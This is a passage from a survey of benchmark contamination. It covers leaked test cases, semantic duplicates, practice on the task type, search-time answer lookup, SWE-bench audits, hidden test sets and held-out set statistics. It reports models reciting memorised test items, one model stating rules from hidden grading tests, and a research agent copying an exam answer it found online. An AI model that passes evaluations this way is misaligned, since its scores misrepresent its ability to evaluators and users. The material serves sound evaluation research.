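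Test questions can end up in training data without anyone intending it. Developers train language models on text collected from much of the web, and researchers publish benchmarks, often with the answers, on sites such as GitHub (for code) and Hugging Face (for datasets and models). A test's content can reach a model in four ways.

| Route | Example | What the model can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim leakage | The training data contain a test's programming problem together with its reference solution | The answers to the leaked cases |
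| Close equivalents in the training data | A test asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a differently written function that does the same | A method for those cases, and sometimes for the rest of the test |
| Training on the type of task | Developers train a model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions, none of them from the test | Practice that helps with every question in that format |
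| Looking answers up during the test | A model with web access finds an exam question and its answer on a homework site | The answers to any cases that are online, even if they appeared after its training |

A test is contaminated when its cases, or close equivalents, are in the training data. Training on the same type of task is often legitimate, and users may want a model that looks things up, but both the training and the lookup can change what a score means.

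### How many copies it takes

A model may not remember a test answer it saw in training. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models trained on 10 or fewer copies scored hardly better than models trained on none, but scores jumped at around 100 copies.

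The models had memorised the text without learning the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero.

The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to commercial models. The largest model in the study had 344 million parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the test set made up about 2% of its training text. Current models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so each copy would be a far smaller share. Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra training on fresh text weakens the effect of the copies, but that larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

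### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows that some much larger models have memorised whole stretches of well-known tests. The study examined four public base models, which have finished the main stage of training on text but have not yet learnt to follow instructions. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a new question. After answering, the model keeps writing questions and answers in the same pattern unless the software stops it. The researchers let the models continue and compared the extra text with the other cases in the same test set.

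After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in the test set, in order, each with its reference solution. None of these problems was in its input. It also reproduced a misspelling from the original, "examble".

The study counted a case as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. For programming problems, a working program that differed from the reference answer did not count. The researchers then recalculated the models' scores from ordinary test runs with every leaked case marked wrong. The last column of the table shows the scores recalculated with the leaked cases left out.

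| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Leaked cases marked wrong | Leaked cases left out (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 | 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 | 78 |

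Marking the leaked cases wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. Its exact recitations are very strong evidence that its training data contained the tests, but the new ranking is not a good measure of ability, because a model gets no credit for a memorized problem even if it could have solved it without having seen it. On HumanEval, ERNIE could not have scored more than 3.7% under this rule, however well it programs.

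Leaving out the leaked cases would keep ERNIE first, but this may be too generous to ERNIE, because the method finds only the cases that a model wrote out. The six HumanEval problems that ERNIE did not write out may also have been in its training data. ERNIE's deserved score is between 69 and 84, and these data cannot narrow that range.

Memory seems to have helped more on hard questions than on easy ones. ERNIE recited 155 of the 448 questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its scores imply that it answered 76% of those correctly and 50% of the others, which is about what the other three models scored on the whole set. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the figures are 92% and 87%. A strong model would have solved most of these easier problems anyway, so remembering them added little.

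Baidu offered the model as a common starting point for research on later stages of training, according to the Chinese technology news report *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B* (IT之家). Researchers who build on it and then test their methods on these benchmarks would start with the same leaked cases in its training data.

### Rules that the model was never given

Hidden tests can leak into training data, just as questions can. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents tasks to carry out on a computer and marks the results with tests hidden from the agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises an audit of this benchmark by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026). In 23.3% of its attempts, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such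 a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the rule.

The study repeated the check with one attempt per task. While solving the tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6.

One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without saying how high or low each voice could go. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A model could partly guess these, because harmony textbooks give similar ranges. Some of the 34 cases may therefore be good guesses, or errors by the automatic judge that counted them. The edited tasks are stronger evidence, because a model that was only guessing sensible rules should have dropped them when the task contradicted them. The study treats the findings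 as signs of leakage, and the evidence doesn't show how the rules reached the model.

### The same problem in other words

Developers usually search their training data for copies of test cases and remove any they find. These searches look for shared strings of text, so they miss rewritten problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test case if learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other.

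One task in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution keeps a list of items still to be processed. A function in the training data does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs share almost no text, but a model that has learnt the function in the training data can pass the test.

The researchers searched all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1% sample from the main stage. A program picked out the texts closest in meaning to each test case, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. All the MBPP problems had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. Even combined, the standard filters would have removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

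The MBPP finding is solid, since about 40% of the closest texts were duplicates. It is also unsurprising, because MBPP consists of basic exercises that any large collection of code will contain. The CodeForces figure is less certain. A problem counted if the judge marked just one of its 100 closest texts as a duplicate, and in a check against human labels the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, 100 independent checks would almost always produce at least one false match. A stronger model rechecked the matches, which should have removed many of these errors. Spiesberger and colleagues treat 76% as a lower bound, but it could still be too high.

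To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split three tests in half and trained Olmo 3 further on copies or semantic duplicates of the cases in one half. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related test. The table gives the change in percentage points. MuSR contains reasoning puzzles told as stories, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Test | Extra training on | Half used for training | Other half | Related test |
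|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +22 | +21 | −1 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +20 to +22 | +20 to +22 | 0 to +2 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +12 | +7 | −1 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | −9 to +2 | −9 to 0 | −1 to +1 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +17 | +2 | −6 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +9 | +7 | +12 |

On MuSR, the model's score rose just as much on the half of the questions it had never seen as on the other half. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to the rest of the test but not to a related one. The evidence for "shallow" is weak, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test for MuSR, where a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. For MBPP, scores rose even more on the related test than on MBPP itself. A stronger model wrote the worked answers used for training, so some of the gain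 may come from imitating its reasoning.

The researchers also tested an amount of duplication that they considered realistic. They trained one version of each of three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by duplicates of MuSR cases, four for each case in one half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, the versions trained on duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than those trained without them. Four duplicates in 10,000 examples matches the rate the researchers estimated for a single MBPP problem, but the duplicates together made up 5% of the data, which is a lot for one kind of puzzle. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse during training.

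If the pattern on MuSR is common, holding back half of a benchmark will not expose this kind of contamination, because scores on the hidden half rise as well. Those scores are accurate in the sense that the model has become better at puzzles of that kind, but they are now weaker evidence that it reasons well about anything else.

### Practising the type of task

The same problem arises when no test case, or even a rewritten one, is in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From late 2023, developers had begun to include more exam-style questions and instructions in the main stage of training. The researchers therefore compared models from before and after November 2023 by fitting the equation

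A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to train it, and r is the score from random guessing. Below the threshold c, models do no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises with log C at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ measures how far ahead newer models are with the same training computation. The estimated lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

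The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point on each test. Models trained with more computation still did better, so the extra training had not made all the models alike.

Leaked test questions could also have produced the original lead, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the model sees no list of options, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Newer models had almost no lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Their lead on MMLU almost vanished when the researchers removed the list. If newer models had simply memorised the answers,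 they should have led in both formats. They were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not think anyone can ban such practice or reliably detect it. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies at 2,340 metres. The organisers did not forbid altitude training, and athletes everywhere adopted it. The researchers likewise propose giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them.

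This method works well for comparing base models, which developers normally train further before use. It is harder to apply to commercial models, because outsiders often cannot train them. It also measures how well a model does after preparation, while a customer may want to know how well the product works as sold. Equal practice would not necessarily cancel the advantage of a model that has memorised the test's answers.

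### Looking up the answers

A model with web access can find test answers that were never in its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents with search tools came across about 3% of the questions in three well-known benchmarks, along with their answers, on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. That would change the overall score by half a point or less, which can be enough to change the rankings at the top of a crowded leaderboard.

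The share can be much higher for older tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers six medical benchmarks, some built from exam questions that many websites reproduce. Alibaba's research agent Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers online to about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the six. In one case, while working on a question from MedQA, another of the six, it found the answer on a homework site, stopped reasoning and copied it. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

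Wang and colleagues report that this inflated scores by up to 4%, most on a set of 149 difficult biology and chemistry questions. But by their own count, the agent found the answers to only three of these questions, which could have raised its score by at most 2 points. The rest of the increase may come from partial clues, or from chance on such a small set.

Cleaning the training data does not close this route. Evaluators can block particular websites, but Han and colleagues found that Hugging Face was probably not the only source. Wang and colleagues recommend closed test environments and records of every page an agent visits.

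### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified shows how leaked answers and faulty cases can reinforce each other. In each task, the model must fix a bug from a public software project. It sees a description of the bug but not the tests, which the project's programmers wrote to check their own fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept 500.

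By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

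Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too strict. In one, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests covered too much. One task's description mentioned a single fault, but its tests also checked the repairs of two others.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82 without inside information, a model without it could score at most about 84%, barely above the best score at the time.

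OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized about the tasks. All three reproduced original repairs or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. The published examples establish that some tasks leaked into the training data, but OpenAI did not report how many each model had memorized.

OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only, which the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the software project had added this setting around version 4.1, and concluded that the solution should include it.

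Memory helps most on tasks that leave out a necessary detail, because a model can't work out that detail through programming skill. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks depend on missing details, and two models can each solve 80% of the rest. A model that remembers nothing about the faulty tasks scores 67%. If the other remembers the missing details for half of them, it scores 75%, which is 8 points higher even though the two are equally good at programming.

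The problem grows as models improve. Once the leading models solve nearly all the fair tasks, those tasks no longer separate them, and a larger share of the remaining differences in score comes from faulty tasks. A higher score may then mainly reflect that a model remembers more of its training data.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It had found fewer signs of leakage in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. But the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%).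 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the 30% of tasks judged to be broken. Some of these were too easy, because their tests accepted incomplete repairs. Apart from those, the two reviews found other faults in roughly 23% to 25% of the tasks, such as tests that were too strict or descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. The model failed only 19.7% of all tasks, so it must have passed some of these as well. The audit does not establish whether the model guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, whether it remembered them, or whether the reviewers were too severe.

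### False alarms and missed leaks

Outsiders rarely have access to a model's training data, so they must infer leakage from the model's behavior. One popular method is to give a model the first part of a test question and check whether it can complete the question word for word. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried this method on seven models, including on mathematics problems published after all of them.

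When the models were given the first 80% of each of these new problems, they completed 6.2% of them exactly, although the problems could not have been in their training data. Many competition problems end with a short request that is easy to guess, such as "Find m+n". When the models were given only 40% or 60% of each problem, they completed none exactly.

Looser matching rules produce more false positives. On MATH-500, the method flagged 8.0% of the problems for Olmo 3 when the completion only had to be similar to the original. The share fell to 1.6% when Anand counted only the problems that models from other families could not complete. For one of the Qwen2.5 models, which other researchers had already suspected of contamination, the share fell from 22.6% to 11.4%, which is still a clear sign of memorization.

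The recitation method in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids most of these problems because the model has to produce a question that was not in its input. But it still produced false matches on WinoGrande, whose questions come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word. A model that sees one sentence can write the other, and all four models "recited" 13% to 14% of the test. The paper warns readers not to treat these matches as leakage but still marks the matched questions wrong in the recalculated scores, which accounts for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek's model lost.

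Leaks can also go unnoticed. Other researchers found that one Qwen2.5 mathematics model could complete more than half of MATH-500 word for word. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek made by training this one further and found almost no such memorization. The further training may have erased the memorized wording but kept some of the benefit of having seen the questions, although the experiment did not test this. Methods that look for exact wording also miss semantic duplicates.

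More elaborate detectors do not solve the problem. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several under realistic conditions, and they were right in only 201 of 335 trials. One could detect exposure even on a small benchmark, but only if the auditor also had similar questions that the model had certainly never seen.

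## What does a hidden test set protect against, and how should it be used?

Leaked test questions are hard to detect afterwards, so many test owners try to prevent leaks by hiding the questions, the answers or both. The main benefit is that developers can't train on the answers. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) showed how much such training can raise scores. They trained a tiny language model, with 139 million parameters, on nine of the ten test sets in HELM Lite, for which Stanford University publishes the questions, answers and scoring code. On all nine, it beat the best model on the official ranking, with 87% on MMLU against 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the tenth, a multiple-choice test, it scored 0%, which is worse than guessing.

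The experiment shows what is possible with a fully public test, and is no evidence that any company has done it.

### Who can see what

In the least strict arrangement, the test's owner gives developers the questions and hides only the answers, as in a Kaggle contest. A stricter owner also hides the questions and runs the models itself. Many owners publish some cases for practice and keep a private set that they use for scoring only rarely, ideally once. The owner may also be a third party, so that no developer grades its own work. Most current tests combine several of these arrangements.

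ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, a model sees a few example puzzles on coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Besides its public tasks, the second version has 120 "semi-private" and 120 private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to rank commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers. It requires the companies to keep none of the data, but acknowledges that tasks may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks, which it uses for the final ranking in its competitions.

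FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see them all, but would not get the solutions to 50 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) later reported that OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to all but 53. In the hardest tier, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions, but neither the problems nor the solutions for the other 20.

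A company that has the questions but not the answers can still pay mathematicians to solve them, or train its model on similar problems. The 20 fully hidden problems are therefore better protected than the 53 that have only their answers hidden.

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, ranks models on private sets of prompts. According to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model normally qualifies only if none of its developer's models have been given those prompts before. Scale AI may make an exception for a major launch, but it then greys out the entry and notes the risk of overfitting.

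The company also built SWE-bench Pro, the programming benchmark that OpenAI recommended and later rejected. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks from other open-source projects, and 276 private tasks from the code of 18 startups. Scale Labs publishes scores for the private tasks but not for the held-out ones.

| Hidden set | Who has the questions | Who has the answers | Main protection |
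|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | ARC Prize; companies' servers receive them during tests | ARC Prize | Agreements to keep no data; a new version about once a year |
| ARC-AGI-2, private | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | The same | Very restricted access |
| FrontierMath, 53 problems | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Epoch AI | OpenAI lacks the solutions |
| FrontierMath, 20 hardest-tier problems | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | OpenAI has neither questions nor solutions |
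| Scale AI's prompt sets | Scale AI; companies' servers receive them during tests | Scale AI | One normal entry per developer and prompt set |
| SWE-bench Pro, private | Scale AI and the startups | The same | The code was never public |

### What secrecy leaves open

Every score that the owner of a hidden test reports still uses up some of the test's query budget. Scale AI allows each developer only one normal entry per prompt set. A developer's next model therefore can't take the same test on equal terms, so Scale AI has to keep writing new prompts. ARC Prize tells companies not to expect repeated tests for improving their models. An owner can also answer more queries by releasing less information with each one, as Thresholdout and the Ladder do.

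A second weakness is that when an outsider tests a company's model through an API, the company's servers receive every question in full. Outsiders cannot check whether the company deletes the questions. Some promises are also informal. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

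The alternative is for developers to give their model to the evaluator, who runs it on the hidden questions. Companies submit face recognition software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs it on images the companies have never seen. For selected open-source entries, ARC Prize audits the code, swaps in the hidden tasks and starts the run itself. But companies with commercial language models rarely hand them over.

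Even if no question leaks, developers learn what kind of question to expect. ARC Prize publishes tasks partly to teach people the format, and a company can write thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. As with MuSR, scores on the hidden tasks may then rise without a general gain in reasoning. Published work may also make a hidden question easier than its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author did not know about.

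Secrecy also makes faulty cases harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in the benchmark, which had been in use since November 2024. After people had checked them, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI found and published the errors itself, but outsiders could have checked only the twelve public problems.

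Outsiders also cannot easily rule out favouritism. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and acknowledged that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it names them, gives them no access to hidden tasks, and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from decisions about that company's tests. Its panel of outside academics reviews the testing policy but not each result.

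Finally, private benchmarks can saturate just as public ones do.

### Private questions and a public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a test owner can guard against leaks without asking for blind trust, by keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for marking answers and combining them into a score. The design is the definition of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the evidence that its scores measure it.

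Their model is the SAT, the American university admission test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the test is useful without seeing the next set of questions. NIST's face-recognition test comes close to this model. NIST keeps the images secret, publishes its protocols, and issues reports that analyse errors as well as rank companies. It also has no product of its own competing in the test.

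Truong and colleagues see the other three of their five cases as further from the ideal. HELM has an excellent public design, but anyone can train on its questions. Scale AI hides its questions well and explains its general method, but it sells training data to AI companies, and that data may resemble the test even if nobody passes on a question. On Chatbot Arena, the constant supply of new requests did not stop companies from publishing only their best private variants.

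The case studies are good evidence that secrecy and openness can coexist, but they do not measure how much less overfitting occurs on private benchmarks than on public ones. The recommendation to hide the scoring rules is also hard to reconcile with the aim of letting outsiders interpret the scores. A customer needs to know, for instance, whether a safety score counts a refusal as a pass.

*Strategic Evaluation*, a mathematical paper by most of the same researchers (Truong, Wang and colleagues), models testing as a game between a developer and an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to users. The developer does best by training only for the evaluator's tasks if the list is published, but by training for everything that might come up if the evaluator draws tasks at random and in secret. Suppose users need twenty skills and the evaluator can test only the eight it knows about.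 A developer who believes that all twenty are equally likely to come up will work on all of them, including the twelve the evaluator can't test.

The advantage fades when the evaluator repeats the test. Suppose there are N possible tasks, and the developer sees the k tasks used in each round once it is over. Even if the developer starts with an accurate view of what users need, it gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test and specialises in that. After t rounds, the proven limit on the users' loss is

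4B × kt/(kt + N),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The loss cannot exceed B anyway, so the guarantee is empty once kt reaches a third of N. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 in each round, that happens in the seventh round.

This is a worst case, and a test that releases only scores would reveal its tasks more slowly. The effect still matters for test owners, because replacing old questions with new ones of the same kinds doesn't stop it. The evaluator has to add kinds of task that it had missed.

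The two papers conflict somewhat, because the first recommends a fully public design, while the second shows a benefit from keeping developers uncertain about what the test covers. A test's owner can partly do both by publishing the evidence behind the test and the broad ability it measures, such as "repairing faults in business software", without listing the particular kinds of fault.

### Running a held-out set inside a team

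A team that builds its own tests can control who sees the cases and how often it uses them for scoring. It first has to decide how to split the cases into a development set and a held-out set. Suppose it has 1,000 support conversations from 50 customers. If it splits the conversations at random, nearly every customer will appear in both sets. A system that learned one customer's product names during development will then do well on the held-out set too, but may fail with a new customer. The team should instead randomly assign whole customers to one set or the other, so that the two sets are alike on average. Code from one project or questions about one document should likewise stay together in one set.

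The score is noisier when several cases come from the same source, as with DROP's questions about shared passages. If there are m cases per source and the correlation between their results is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten cases per source and a correlation of 0.1, it is about 1.4 times as large.

The team also needs a log of every query. Each entry should record the version tested, who or what requested the test, the result, and whether anyone read individual cases. The scoring program should write the log automatically, since a coding agent can make thousands of queries overnight. The team can then use the log to apply the bit-counting formula. On 200 held-out cases, a single score for a version fixed in advance may be wrong by up to 9.6 points at 95% confidence. That limit rises to 16 points if the version could depend on ten earlier pass-or-fail replies,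 and to 38 points if it could depend on ten earlier exact scores. These are worst cases, but they show why a small set should go unused for most of a project.

Before opening the hidden set, the team should write down the exact version it will test (including instructions and settings), how many times it will run each case, and what result would stop the release. It should also try the scoring program on validation cases, because a bug found after the set is open would force the team to look again with some knowledge of the results. If the team is still choosing between two versions, it can score both at once and allow for the comparison when interpreting the results. It should not score one and then adjust the other before scoring it.

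A test set is no longer held out once somebody has read its cases or changed the system because of its results. The team can keep using it as validation data, but needs another set for the next final score. Preparing for this is easiest at the start. A team with 1,000 reserved cases could divide them into five sets of 200 and open one for each major release. That would give the team five held-out measurements, but each would be less precise, with a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 1.3 for an 80% score.

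The team should also decide in advance when to retire a set, because good scores make a set tempting to keep. It might cap the number of versions scored and choose an expiry date, and retire the set early if cases leak or if the set no longer distinguishes the best systems. ARC Prize's roughly annual new versions serve a similar purpose. Publishing the questions after retirement also lets outsiders check whether faulty cases affected past scores, without compromising the next test.

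### Comparing old and held-out scores

A held-out set also allows a simple check for overfitting, by comparing the system's score on the old cases with its score on the held-out ones. Suppose a team has developed a system on 500 cases and then opens 200 held-out ones, with scores near 80%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 3.3 points.

A gap therefore has to exceed 1.96 × 3.3, or about 6.6 points, to be distinguishable from noise. If the cases come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the threshold rises to 9 points.

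A smaller gap does not show that the old score was sound. If the true gap is 5 points, the observed gap will exceed the 6.6-point threshold only about one time in three. Adding old cases would hardly help, because most of the noise comes from the smaller set. Even an unlimited number of them would lower the threshold only to 5.5 points. With 2,000 cases in each set, it would be 2.5 points.

In FrontierMath's easier tiers, for example, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

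The easier tiers had only 53 problems with hidden solutions, so the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points and a 95% interval from about −5 to 25 points. In the hardest tier, the model solved 7 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI could access and 11 of the 20 whose solutions were hidden. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, according to an exact test for small samples. These results don't suggest that OpenAI's access helped the model, but there were too few problems to detect a moderate advantage.

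The check also assumes that the two sets were drawn in the same way. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the startups' private ones. That gap is about three standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. Scale Labs interprets the private score as a more realistic measure of generalisation, but the startups' code may be harder to repair than open-source code. The 858 held-out tasks would make a better comparison because they also come from open-source projects.

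ARC Prize allows for such differences in its rules. It accepts an open-source entry's new score if the public and semi-private results agree within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The wider limits are for versions whose public and semi-private sets differ in difficulty. On ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder, so ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher.

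The 3-point limit looks too narrow. For a system that solves half the tasks, the standard error on 120 independent semi-private tasks is 4.6 points. Even if its public score were exactly right, its semi-private score would differ from it by more than 3 points about half the time. Carefully matching the two sets may reduce this noise, but it would have to remove much of it for the limit to be reasonable.

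ARC Prize also tracks the gap over time and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But when one set is harder, the gap also narrows as systems approach the ceiling on both sets, as it did on CIFAR-10.

### Reporting a tuning procedure instead of its winner

Teams increasingly leave the choice of instructions for a model to software, which tries many versions and keeps the best. The winner's score is then inflated by luck, as with the best of 20 versions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that reports a different quantity. It estimates how well the tuning procedure's output will do on new cases, given the candidates that the search produced. The method works as follows:

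1. The software searches for good instructions using its own development cases, and the team freezes the resulting shortlist.
2. The team takes a separate pool of cases and splits it at random into two halves.
3. It scores every candidate on the first half and gives higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. It scores them on the second half and takes the weighted average.
5. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.

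Within each split, the team chooses the weights on one half and measures the result on the other. It then uses a statistical procedure to calculate an interval that allows for chance variation in both halves.

In the paper's simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 cases, the winner's score was 4.29 points too high on average. The usual 95% interval around it contained the true score in only 49% of the trials. Intervals based on SIREN contained it in about 94% of them.

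Zhang and colleagues then tested the method on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with eleven language models, two kinds of tuning software and four budgets. For mathematics with random search, the winner's score averaged 3.06 points above their reference value, and it correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default instructions in 21 of 44 cases. SIREN's average error was −0.01 points, and its estimate indicated this correctly in 42 of the 44.

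Most of that contrast probably comes from the choice of reference value. SIREN gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its score as a fraction and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best candidates. The MMLU-Pro experiments used τ = 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. Three candidates that score 80%, 78% and 70% would get weights of 35%, 34% and 31%. The reference value uses the same weighting, so it is close to the average of the whole shortlist. Even if luck played no part, the winner will score above that average because it is better than some of the others.

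An appendix compares each method with its own target. For the winner's score, that target is the value of the candidate the team would actually choose. The average errors are almost the same, 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both are right about tuning in 165 of the 176 cases. But this calculation treats the candidates' observed scores as their true scores, so it cannot measure how much luck those scores contained. The MMLU-Pro results therefore don't establish how large the inflation was in real tuning.

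In a smaller experiment with law questions, the researchers reran the whole search 20 times and kept some questions out of each run entirely. SIREN's estimate was only 0.66 points higher than the same weighted mixture's score on those questions.

SIREN suits a researcher who wants to compare tuning methods, if τ is small enough for the weights to resemble the choice people will make in practice. With τ = 0.01, the same three candidates would get weights of 88%, 12% and almost nothing. A team about to release one version can get a more direct answer by choosing that version on one part of the pool and scoring it once on the rest.

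## Do freshly written cases keep a test informative?

A hidden test set works only while nobody leaks it and its owner answers few queries. A fresh case, written or collected after developers finished the system, avoids both problems. Developers cannot have trained the system on that case, chosen a version because it passed, or fixed the system after it failed.

A model can't have seen a case written after its training ended, but it may still have been trained on thousands of similar questions. Later models may also have seen the case itself. A case written in March is fresh for a model finished in February, but perhaps not for its successor finished in June.

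Evaluators can write new cases using the same procedure as an existing test, collect material that appeared after a model was trained, or generate cases with a program or another model.

### A second GSM8K

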